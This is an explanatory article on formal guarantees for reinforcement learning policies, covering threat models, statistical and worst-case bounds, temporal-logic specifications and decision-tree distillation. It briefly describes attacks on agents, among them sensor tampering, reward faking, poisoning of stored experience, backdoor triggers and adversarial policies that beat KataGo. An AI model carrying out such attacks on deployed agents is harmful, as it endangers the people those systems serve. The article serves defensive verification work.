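# Formal security and verification guarantees for reinforcement learning agents

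## Learned policies and what a guarantee about them says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more total reward. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots and energy management. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that it has also become central to the later training stages of large language models.

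Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The rule is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network rather than written down, and the usual evidence in its favour is a good score in tests. That may be enough for a game, but for a car or a power grid, people want a mathematical statement that the policy will meet some requirement, with an argument that others can check. Delgrange writes that the guarantees of classical learning theory no longer hold once deep networks are used, and that correctness in general cannot yet be guaranteed. Researchers can guarantee narrower claims, and much of the difficulty is in stating exactly how narrow they are.

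### Environments, policies and networks

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, which is the average over many runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

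Some policies pick one action for each state, while others assign probabilities to the actions and sample one. Policies also differ in memory. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) separates memoryless policies, which use only the current state, from finite-memory policies, which use a bounded stretch of past observations, and infinite-memory policies, which may use the entire history. Memory matters for proofs because a policy with memory can respond differently to the same observation at different times.

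A small example makes all this concrete. A robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. Write d for its true distance from the wall in metres, and x for the reading of its distance sensor, which is off by at most 0.4 m in either direction. The policy computes

max(0, x − 2) − 0.5

and moves the robot forward 1 m if the result is positive. Otherwise the robot stands still. It starts at least 1 m from the wall and must never come nearer than 1 m.

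The state of this environment is d, and the transitions are deterministic. The action "forward" reduces d by 1, and "stand still" leaves it unchanged. The reward could be one point per metre travelled, but the safety requirement does not depend on the reward. Strictly speaking, the environment is a partially observable MDP, because the policy receives x and never d.

The formula is also a very small neural network. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write each layer of a network as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes each result through a simple function σ. The most common choice of σ in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The robot's network has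 one ReLU with weight 1 and bias −2, then an output with weight 1, bias −0.5 and no ReLU. A reading of 3 gives 1 after the ReLU and 0.5 at the output, so the robot moves. A reading of 2.3 gives 0.3 and then −0.2, so it stays. It also stays at every reading of 2 or less, because the output is then −0.5.

A reader can work out from these four numbers that the robot moves exactly when x exceeds 2.5. The numbers were picked by hand to keep the arithmetic easy; normally, training would set them. A network with a million weights may well contain the same kind of rule, but no single weight corresponds to it.

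### Why good test scores fall short

Liu and colleagues give the basic objection to testing a network, which is that the inputs are effectively infinite in number, so a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on an input outside it. Policies have a further problem because, unlike an image classifier, a policy influences its own later inputs, since each action helps to determine the next state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can therefore be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, through small errors that add up over a long run.

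When a policy learns from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, how fast its errors compound depends on whether its actions are discrete or continuous. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the gap between error on the expert's data and error in execution grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the gap can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own and even when the expert is smooth and deterministic. In their proof, the learner faces one of two systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate the expert destabilises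 one of the two systems, so that small errors there grow into large ones.

The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning, which also works from a fixed batch of data, but not agents that keep practising in their environment. The problem does not arise when the expert data cover the possible situations widely enough, and in the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also avoided it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same theorem and concludes that a better learning procedure alone will not help, so the remedy has to come from the form of the actions and how people collect the data.

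An agent that practises in its environment does visit the states its own mistakes lead to, but both the agent and a tester seldom reach the rare ones. Suppose the corridor robot had a worse sensor, with independent errors spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6 m, and stood 1.95 m from the wall. It would move, and so break its rule, only if a reading exceeded 2.5 m. That requires an error above 0.55 m, which has a chance of about 4% per reading. A tester who watched one reading would probably see no violation. But the robot keeps taking readings while it stands still, and the chance that it breaks the rule within 100 readings is almost 99%.

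In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how hard it is to find trained agents' rare failures by random testing. As a rule of thumb, confidence that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε test runs, so showing that a car crashes less than once per 100 million miles takes at least 100 million miles of driving. Their simulated humanoid, trained to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked against each other.

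They then searched for failures deliberately by training a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and starting test episodes from the positions it rated as risky. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. This makes bugs much faster to find, but the method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

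Average scores are even less informative when an opponent deliberately searches for failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and the adversary won more than 97% of games. It wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts have learned to do the same unaided.

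Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the resulting agent never lost to the original adversary. After further training, using 8% as much computation as the defence, the adversary was again winning, in 92% of games. The second defence alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and produced an agent that beat nearly every adversary it had faced. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the agent, won 81% of games against it. The third defence, a different network architecture, did not remove the weakness either.

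### The general form of a guarantee

Formal verification is the practice of proving by mathematical argument that a system meets a precise requirement. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives its traditional form as M ⊨ P, "the model M satisfies the property P", and adds that for systems which interact with their surroundings it is common to write the environment E into the statement, so that the assumptions about it are in plain view. For a policy that might face an opponent, the attacker belongs there too. The general form is then:

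for every environment in a set E and every attacker in a set A, property P holds, either with certainty or with a stated probability and confidence.

For the corridor robot, E contains every corridor in which a move covers exactly 1 m and the robot starts at least 1 m from the wall. A contains every sequence of sensor errors of at most 0.4 m, including sequences chosen by an adversary trying to cause a collision. P is the requirement that the true distance d never falls below 1 m. A short argument covers every possible move, which no number of test drives could do. The robot moves only if the sensor reading x exceeds 2.5 m, so d exceeds 2.1 m before the move and 1.1 m after it.

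The argument also depends on how well the two sets are chosen. If the wheels slip and a move covers 1.2 m, a robot at 2.11 m can end up 0.91 m from the wall. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this corridor, which lies outside E. Practitioners knew about this problem long before learned policies. *Sciduction* (2012) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, sometimes with a certificate of correctness that others can check. It warns that a faulty environment model lets bugs through.

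Security research contributes a way to define A, starting with a threat model that states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Tseng and colleagues, for example, let their adversary run the victim's network on any input but gave it no access to the weights. They had no way to rule out attacks that nobody had trained yet, which formal verification aims to do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that model checking, one of the main verification techniques, explores all possible executions of a model and either confirms the property for all of them or returns an execution that violates it. The paper distinguishes this from falsification, which only searches for violations and so gives weaker assurance when it finds none. Without a defined attacker, though, even an exhaustive proof may cover nothing worse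 than ordinary sensor noise.

### Worst-case, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

Under a worst-case guarantee, P holds for every member of E and A, however unlikely. The argument about the robot's moves gives this kind of guarantee.

A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation using a model whose probabilities are known. The figure of about 4% for the robot with the poor sensor is a probabilistic result. It follows from the assumed spread of errors, so calculating it doesn't require running the robot.

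A statistical guarantee is based on sampled runs, so it needs two numbers. *SMC-ES* (2026) gives a typical guarantee for control policies: if the checking algorithm stops without finding a counterexample, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the probability of failure is at most ε. Here ε bounds how often the policy fails, and δ bounds the risk that a lucky sample made the policy look safer than it is. In the simplest version, the policy is run N independent times without a failure. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of this would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so N must be large enough to bring that bound down to δ. This takes 299 clean runs for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and about three million for ε at one in a million and the same δ.

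People accept the weaker claim because sampling scales to larger models. Exact probabilistic checking must account for every state of the model, and the number of states grows very rapidly in realistic applications. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) describes this as trading an exact result for an approximate one at a stated confidence, which requires less computing power. A more important limitation for security is that the sampled runs must come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment, and an attacker need not follow that distribution.

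Published work often combines different kinds of guarantee. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) study environments with unknown transition probabilities. They use sampling to obtain a set of candidate values with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a bound that holds up to a stated error with a stated confidence. They then prove safety for every environment in that set. The result is a worst-case guarantee over the set, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the real environment. Terminology also varies. Marzari and colleagues divide the field into formal and probabilistic methods and count sampling among the latter, so it helps to check whether a number described as "probabilistic" came from a model or from a sample.

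### Soundness and completeness

A guarantee also depends on the verifier used to establish it. For a neural network f, Liu and colleagues define the verification problem as checking whether the output f(x) lies in a set Y whenever the input x lies in a set X. A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete always correctly determines whether the property holds.

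Suppose we want to verify that the robot stands still for every reading from 0.6 to 2.4, the possible readings when d is between 1 and 2. The true outputs run from −0.5 to −0.1, so the property holds. A fast verifier might compute only a rough outer range, such as −0.5 to 0.1. Because that range includes positive numbers, the verifier must return "unknown", which makes it sound but incomplete. A program that tested a thousand readings, found no failures and reported "holds" would happen to be right, but it would still be unsound.

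Incompleteness can waste users' time, but many verifiers are designed to be incomplete because it makes them faster. An unsound verifier provides no guarantee, and unsoundness can go unnoticed even in well-regarded methods. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) notes that the common stopping rule of value iteration, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in model checking, was found to allow arbitrarily wrong results. Researchers have since fixed it in many settings. Statistical tools have received much less of this scrutiny, though their stated confidence of 95% is also meaningful only if the method errs at most 5% of the time.

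### Representation, attack and reach

Manganaris and colleagues name three well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies: people cannot easily interpret them, adversarial inputs can mislead them, and they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training. Each weakness suggests a question to ask about any policy and any guarantee made about it.

How hard a policy is to verify depends partly on the form of its input. The corridor robot receives one number and applies a rule with a single threshold, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to verify it. If the same robot steered by camera, X would have to describe every image that a wall 1.5 m away can produce, and nobody has a formula for that set.

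A claim about how well a policy stands up to attack needs a number. The robot's rule tolerates sensor errors of up to 0.5 m, so the 0.4 m in its definition leaves a margin of 0.1 m, but the sensor with errors of up to 0.6 m can make it fail.

**Guarantees beyond the training data** Delgrange imagines a delivery agent that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has hardly any data from there and none on the forklifts that use it. The agent will take the shortcut unless the verifier marks it as uncertified.

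## Stating the attacker and the property to be proved

Anyone proving a guarantee must first specify a set of environments E, a set of attackers A and a property P. The attackers are the easiest to forget. Behzadan and Munir (2018) point out in *The Faults in Our π\*s* that an attacker can force a self-driving agent with a provably safe policy into collisions by tampering with its sensor input. If the safety proof assumed working sensors, it does not cover this attack.

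### Where an attacker can reach the agent

Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) sort attacks by the part of the MDP they change: the state, the action, the environment or the reward. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) also considers attackers who control another agent in the same environment, as in the attack that beat KataGo. Together with Behzadan and Munir's list, this gives six places to check for attacks.

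| Attack point | What the attacker does | Example with a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Alters what the sensors report | Blinds the cameras with a laser |
| Actions | Replaces the action the policy chose | Makes the car turn right instead of going straight on |
| Rewards | Alters the reward during training | Fakes GPS signals, so that the reward for nearing the destination is wrong |
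| Dynamics | Changes the surroundings themselves | Rearranges obstacles on the road to steer the car's route |
| Training data | Inserts or edits stored experience | Breaks into the memory from which the agent learns |
| Other agents | Controls another participant | Puts a car with a malicious policy into the traffic |

The attack point determines which part of the guarantee has to change. False observations don't change the real state, so a proof must track both the true distance and the reported one. Attacks on actions or dynamics change how one state leads to the next, so E has to include the altered transitions. An attack on rewards or training data changes the policy itself. A proof about the trained weights still holds, because it doesn't depend on how they were produced. But it covers only a specified set of inputs, and a backdoor can be triggered by an input outside that set.

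Many of these attacks have standard names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy to give standards and practice guides a common language. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), lists evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse among its keywords. For a reinforcement learning agent, evasion means feeding misleading input to a trained policy, and poisoning means corrupting what the policy learns from.

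### Knowledge, budget and aim

Demontis and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows nothing, and gray-box in between. They concede that the white-box case is often unrealistic, but it is the right one for a worst-case evaluation. A proof against a white-box attacker also covers every attacker who knows less and has no additional capabilities.

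Keeping the weights secret is weak protection. An attacker can train a substitute agent on the same task, work out an attack on the substitute and use it on the real target. When Behzadan and Munir tried this on agents that learned to play video games, more than 70% of the altered inputs made for one agent also worked on another.

The perturbation budget needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. For a camera image, one norm counts the altered pixels, which suits an attacker who may repaint ten pixels completely. Another takes the largest change to any single pixel, which suits an attacker who may shift every pixel by 1%. The corridor robot receives only one number, so the size of a change is its absolute value in metres.

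A budget can also limit how often the attacker acts. Behzadan and Munir allow for both kinds of limit, with a maximum number of pixels altered per step and at most one altered frame in every N. Limiting how often the attacker acts may protect the agent less than it seems to. They describe experiments by Lin and colleagues on five Atari games, in which altering a well-chosen 25% of the observations did as much damage as altering all of them.

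Finally, the threat model includes the attacker's goal. Security engineers distinguish integrity (the system does what its designer intended), availability (it works when needed) and confidentiality (its secrets stay secret). An attacker violates the corridor robot's integrity by driving it into the wall, its availability by tricking it into standing still all day, and its confidentiality by copying its policy. A proof that the robot never hits the wall does not protect against the other two attacks.

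In the complete threat model for the robot, the attacker controls only the distance sensor, knows the policy's weights and the true distance at every step, may shift every reading by up to 0.4 m, and wants the robot to come closer than 1 m to the wall.

### A security game for a policy

Cryptographers turn this kind of description into a game with exact rules. One player, the challenger, runs the system honestly, and the other, the adversary, attacks it within the rules. In a common game for encryption, the adversary submits two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one and encrypts it, and the adversary must say which it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the encryption is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than that. The definition covers every attack the rules permit, including those nobody has thought of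 yet.

A game for a policy under observation attack has five parameters: a policy π, an environment M, a per-step budget ε, a number of steps T and a set B of bad states. The game runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a starting state s₀ and gives the attacker full descriptions of π and M.
2. At each step t, the challenger shows the attacker the state sₜ and the true observation oₜ. The attacker returns a false observation oₜ′ with ‖oₜ′ − oₜ‖ ≤ ε.
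3. The challenger computes the action π(oₜ′), applies it and draws the next state from M.
4. The attacker wins if any state from s₀ to s_T lies in B.

The policy is secure at level p if every attacker wins with probability at most p.

For the corridor robot, B contains every state with d below 1 m, and oₜ is the true distance. With ε = 0.4 m, the argument about the robot's moves shows that no attacker can win, however large T is, so p = 0. If ε is 0.6 m and the robot starts 1.95 m from the wall, random errors of that size rarely cause a violation on any one reading, but an attacker can report 2.55 m and win on the first move.

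The rules for choosing the starting state also affect p. Each move covers exactly 1 m, so the digits after the decimal point in the robot's distance never change, and an attacker with a budget of 0.6 m can win only if the robot at some point stands more than 1.9 m but less than 2 m away. If the challenger draws the starting distance uniformly between 2 and 10 m, this happens 10% of the time, and p is 0.1. If the attacker can choose the starting distance, p is 1. A reader told only that the robot is "secure against sensor errors of up to 0.6 m with probability 90%" would not know which rule was used.

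Most cryptographic definitions limit the adversary's computing power, because an unlimited adversary could try every key. The game above has no such limit, so a proof covers even false readings that no real attacker could find in a lifetime. With a different winning condition, such as pushing the total reward below some level, the same game describes what certificates against observation attacks must bound.

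### Writing the property

The simplest kind of property, and the easiest to check, is an input-output condition on the network alone, such as the requirement that the robot stand still for every reading from 0.6 to 2.4. This condition leaves out the environment, so it still takes a separate argument to show that standing still at those readings keeps the robot away from the wall.

A second kind of property bounds the probability of reaching a bad state within a stated number of steps. The property should include the number of steps because the robot with the poor sensor is likely to stay safe through one reading but almost certain to fail within 100.

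Some requirements concern the order of events, and for these engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for specifying systems in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. It starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, and combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators about time:

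- G a, "always a": a is true at every step.
- F a, "eventually a": a is true at some step.
- a U b, "a until b": b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that.
- X a, "next a": a is true at the next step.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three classic control tasks as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole is G up, driving a car to a hilltop is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G up. The order of the operators matters, since G F up requires only that the pendulum come up again and again.

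Two sentences about the corridor robot translate as follows. "The robot never comes nearer than 1 m to the wall" becomes

G safe,

where "safe" means d ≥ 1. "The robot keeps driving until it is less than 3 m from the wall" becomes

driving U near,

where "near" means d < 3 and "driving" means that the robot moves forward at that step. With sensor errors of at most 0.4 m the robot satisfies both. At 3 m or more the reading is at least 2.6 m, so the robot drives on. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 m can report 2.45 m when the robot is 3.05 m away, and it will stand there for as long as the attacker likes. That breaks the second formula and leaves the first one intact.

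In a random environment, some runs satisfy a formula and others do not, so the property is a bound on the probability of satisfying it, such as "G safe holds with probability at least 0.99". An agent with an LTL objective tries to maximize that probability.

### What an agent cannot learn with a guarantee

An agent that learns by trial and error usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so the natural property to prove is a PAC guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines this as a guarantee that, after a number of episodes stated in advance, the algorithm will with probability at least 1 − δ output a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of episodes may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

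Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. For LTL, Yang and colleagues proved that they exist only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "a is true for two steps". This rules out "always" and "eventually". Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no such algorithm exists for the two basic cases, staying safe forever and reaching a goal at some point.

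For example, suppose an agent in a small environment stands on a ledge and must never fall, which is G ¬fallen in LTL. It has two actions. "Stay" makes it fall with probability p and otherwise keeps it on the ledge. "Leave" takes it down a path that ends in either a fall or permanent safety, with equal probability.

If p is exactly 0, the best policy is to stay forever, which always succeeds, while leaving succeeds half the time. If p is instead one in a million, the chance of still being on the ledge after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Staying forever is then certain to fail, so the best policy is to leave at once.

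An agent that has stayed 1,000 times without slipping has learned almost nothing about which case it is in, because even with p at one in a million it had a 99.9% chance of seeing no slip. Collecting more data does not solve this. Whatever number of samples is fixed in advance, some smaller p makes the two cases look the same, so the algorithm would have to output the same policy in both. If that policy commits with probability q to staying forever, it falls short of the best by 0.5(1 − q) in the first case and by at least 0.5q in the second, so the shortfall is at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

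Alur and colleagues give an environment with an even more extreme reversal. If two of its probabilities drop from 1 to any value below 1, the best policy for the new environment has no chance of satisfying the requirement in the old one. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a small enough error in the estimated probabilities reduces the discounted reward only slightly.

Yang and colleagues put a number on the difficulty. In their construction, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens, and the learner doesn't know which action is which. Until it has seen one of these rare transitions it can only guess. An algorithm that may fail with probability at most δ therefore needs at least

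N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5% that is 230 samples when p is 1% and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million, and the number grows without limit as p approaches zero. The bound applies even if the learner may sample any state it likes instead of having to travel there. When Yang and colleagues ran existing LTL learning algorithms on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

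The theorem applies to learning from samples in an unknown environment, not to proofs from a known model. For the corridor robot, G safe is a claim about an infinite horizon, yet a few lines of arithmetic settle it because E fixes the length of every move.

### Ways round the result

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use a finite horizon. If the agent on the ledge has to survive only 1,000 steps, a slip rate of one in a million gives it a 0.1% chance of slipping, and staying is the right choice in both cases. A risk too small to show up in the data is then also too small to matter much. However, the guarantee doesn't apply beyond the horizon, and longer horizons require many more episodes. For general reward problems with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, Steier gives the required number of episodes as proportional to SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling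 the horizon multiplies the number by about eight.

Discounting has a similar effect, because events far in the future count for almost nothing. Suppose a fall at step t carries a penalty of γᵗ, with γ = 0.99. If the agent slips with probability one in a million per step, staying on the ledge forever has an expected penalty of only about 0.0001, even though the agent is certain to fall eventually. Discounting makes the problem learnable by changing the objective. Some methods choose γ so close to 1 that the best discounted policy is also the best LTL policy, but as Alur and colleagues note, how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

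One can also assume a lower bound on the probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, then 1,000 trials without a slip practically rule one out. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a PAC guarantee for LTL under this assumption. The bound then becomes part of E, and somebody has to justify it. That may be possible for a board game with dice, but it seems much harder for hardware faults on a real robot.

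The last route replaces the formula with an average reward per step over an infinite run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that no general translation preserves the best policy if the reward may depend only on the current step, but that one exists if the reward comes from a reward machine, a small automaton that remembers a limited amount about the run so far. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to the best policy, which answers two questions Alur and colleagues had left open. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the algorithm is only guaranteed to converge eventually. An agent that keeps experimenting will at some point see the slip, but nobody can say after how many trials its policy becomes trustworthy.

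### When the formula misses the intent

A proved property may still not be the intended one. For example, a corridor robot with a flat battery satisfies G safe ("always safe") without moving. Adding "driving U near" fixes this gap, but gaps in larger specifications are harder to see.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, document one in the mine pump, a standard test problem for programs that build controllers from formulas. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when methane is present, because pumping could set off an explosion. In LTL, the two guarantees are

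G (highwater → X pump) and G (methane → X ¬pump).

If high water and methane occur together, no controller can satisfy both guarantees. For simplicity, the specification therefore assumes that they never do, written G (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). The full formula has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", and some controller satisfies it.

If the water rises while methane is in the mine, the assumption is false. An "if … then" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows, so a controller that runs the pump in the methane still satisfies the formula, and a verifier would be right to report "holds". Georgescu and colleagues describe the controller's behaviour from the moment the assumption fails as undefined with respect to the original specification.

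Their remedy is a monitor that checks for broken assumptions while the system runs. When an assumption fails, a second program weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened. If no controller can then meet the guarantees, the program weakens those too. An engineer can read the new formula and see what the program has weakened. But the original specification did not specify whether a flooded mine is better or worse than an explosion, and that was for the people who wrote it to decide.

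## Choosing a representation that can be checked

After specifying the attacker and the property, an engineer still has to check the policy, and the difficulty depends on how the policy is represented. The engineer can keep the trained network and look for a verifier that can handle it, or copy what the network has learned into a simpler representation, verify the copy, and use it in place of the network.

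Copying is attractive because the copy can be much simpler than the network. The corridor robot's whole network can be replaced by one line without changing any action: if x > 2.5, move forward, otherwise stand still. Copies of larger policies are rarely exact, and a proof about an inexact copy doesn't carry over to the network. If a copy chose the network's action in 99% of steps and the disagreements were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of matching the network throughout a 200-step run. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the copy and accept whatever performance it has lost.

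### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

In a decision tree, each yes-or-no test compares one number from the input with a threshold, and the result leads to another test or to a leaf that contains an action. The robot's one-line rule is a tree with one test and two leaves, and a larger tree is a short program of nested if-statements. Trees suit verifiers because each leaf assigns one action to a box-shaped region of inputs.

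Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 practice runs it had reached a reward of 104 out of 200. Their own algorithm, VIPER, first trains a neural network (the expert) and then distils it, which means training a simpler model to imitate it. The expert can come from any reinforcement learning algorithm for a single agent, as *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, points out. VIPER repeats five steps:

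1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert acts.
2. Label each state with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which a state is more likely to appear the more a wrong action there would cost.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample.

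After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Step 1, which comes from an older algorithm called DAGGER, is there to limit the compounding of imitation errors. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 4, where the weight of a state s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the expert. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst possible action in s.

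Suppose the corridor robot earns one point per metre, with a discount factor of 0.9, and loses 100 points if it comes too close to the wall, which also ends the run. At 5.5 m from the wall, an ideal expert drives forward four times and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.44. Standing still for one step first delays these rewards and lowers the total by 0.34. At 1.5 m, the expert stands still and earns nothing, while driving forward loses 100 points. A training example at 1.5 m therefore gets about 290 times the weight of one at 5.5 m.

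Without weights, a copy can agree with the expert almost everywhere and still be useless. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the expert walks left along a row of states, then moves down at one of them to collect a reward. A policy that always walks left differs from the expert in only that state but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees with the expert nearly everywhere but reaches a second reward almost as large.

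"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves that the weights can tighten the bound on the reward lost through imitation. The older bound can grow with the square of the run's length, but the new one grows only in proportion to the length if the learner is accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most reward. The proof requires a learner with a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. The weighting is therefore a heuristic in VIPER, and any guarantee about the tree has to come from verifying it afterwards.

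### What the trees made provable

The clearest case in the 2018 paper is a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a bouncing ball from getting past. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies repeatedly. Both the ball's motion and the tree follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so the claim can be written as one large formula of linear inequalities. The Z3 solver can then search for a starting position that violates it.

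Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers used this to find the region where the tree chose badly, then added one rule at the top of the tree to override its choices there. Z3 then confirmed in under five seconds that no counterexamples remained. Widening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also worked, although that changes the environment rather than the policy. The original network did not fail from the same starting position, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

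The remaining results are narrower. For cart-pole, a tree with a single question achieved a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. For the original Atari version of Pong, nobody had a model of the game's dynamics, so the researchers could only check how far an input can move before the tree changes its action. This check took under three seconds per state for a tree of 769 nodes. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It was checking a network trained separately for the comparison, so the times show only roughly how much faster a tree is to verify.

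### Using failed proofs as training data

In 2018, a person had to study the counterexample to repair a tree. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It also uses a newer method that lets it skip the expert and train the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Its verifier starts with the box of all permitted starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and moves each piece forward one step under the action that applies there. It repeats this until a piece touches a forbidden region or the time limit runs out. Because the verifier rounds the pieces outwards at each step, it is sound but incomplete, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

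When a piece reaches the forbidden region, VESPA traces it back several steps to a point where the agent might still have avoided that region. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs from such points, and verifies the new tree.

On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. That is a large advance on ten steps, but less than half of the 200 the researchers were aiming for. The same loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. In 53 of 60 runs on a second task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, VESPA turned a policy that failed verification into one that provably reaches the goal from every permitted starting position. The runs aren't fully independent, because the researchers included each trained tree twice, once with its redundant nodes removed.

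None of the cart-pole trees with nearly perfect scores passed verification for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these failures could be false alarms. Even so, a high score is evidently a poor predictor of how much a verifier can prove.

### What distillation costs in reward

VIPER's perfect cart-pole score came from a version of the task that ends after 200 steps. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that Vos and Verwer (2024) measured an average of 367 on the later 500-step version. In that paper's own runs, VIPER scored 457 with trees at most five questions deep and 480 with trees at most eight deep. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to get within about 4% of the network's reward (4,014 against 4,189).

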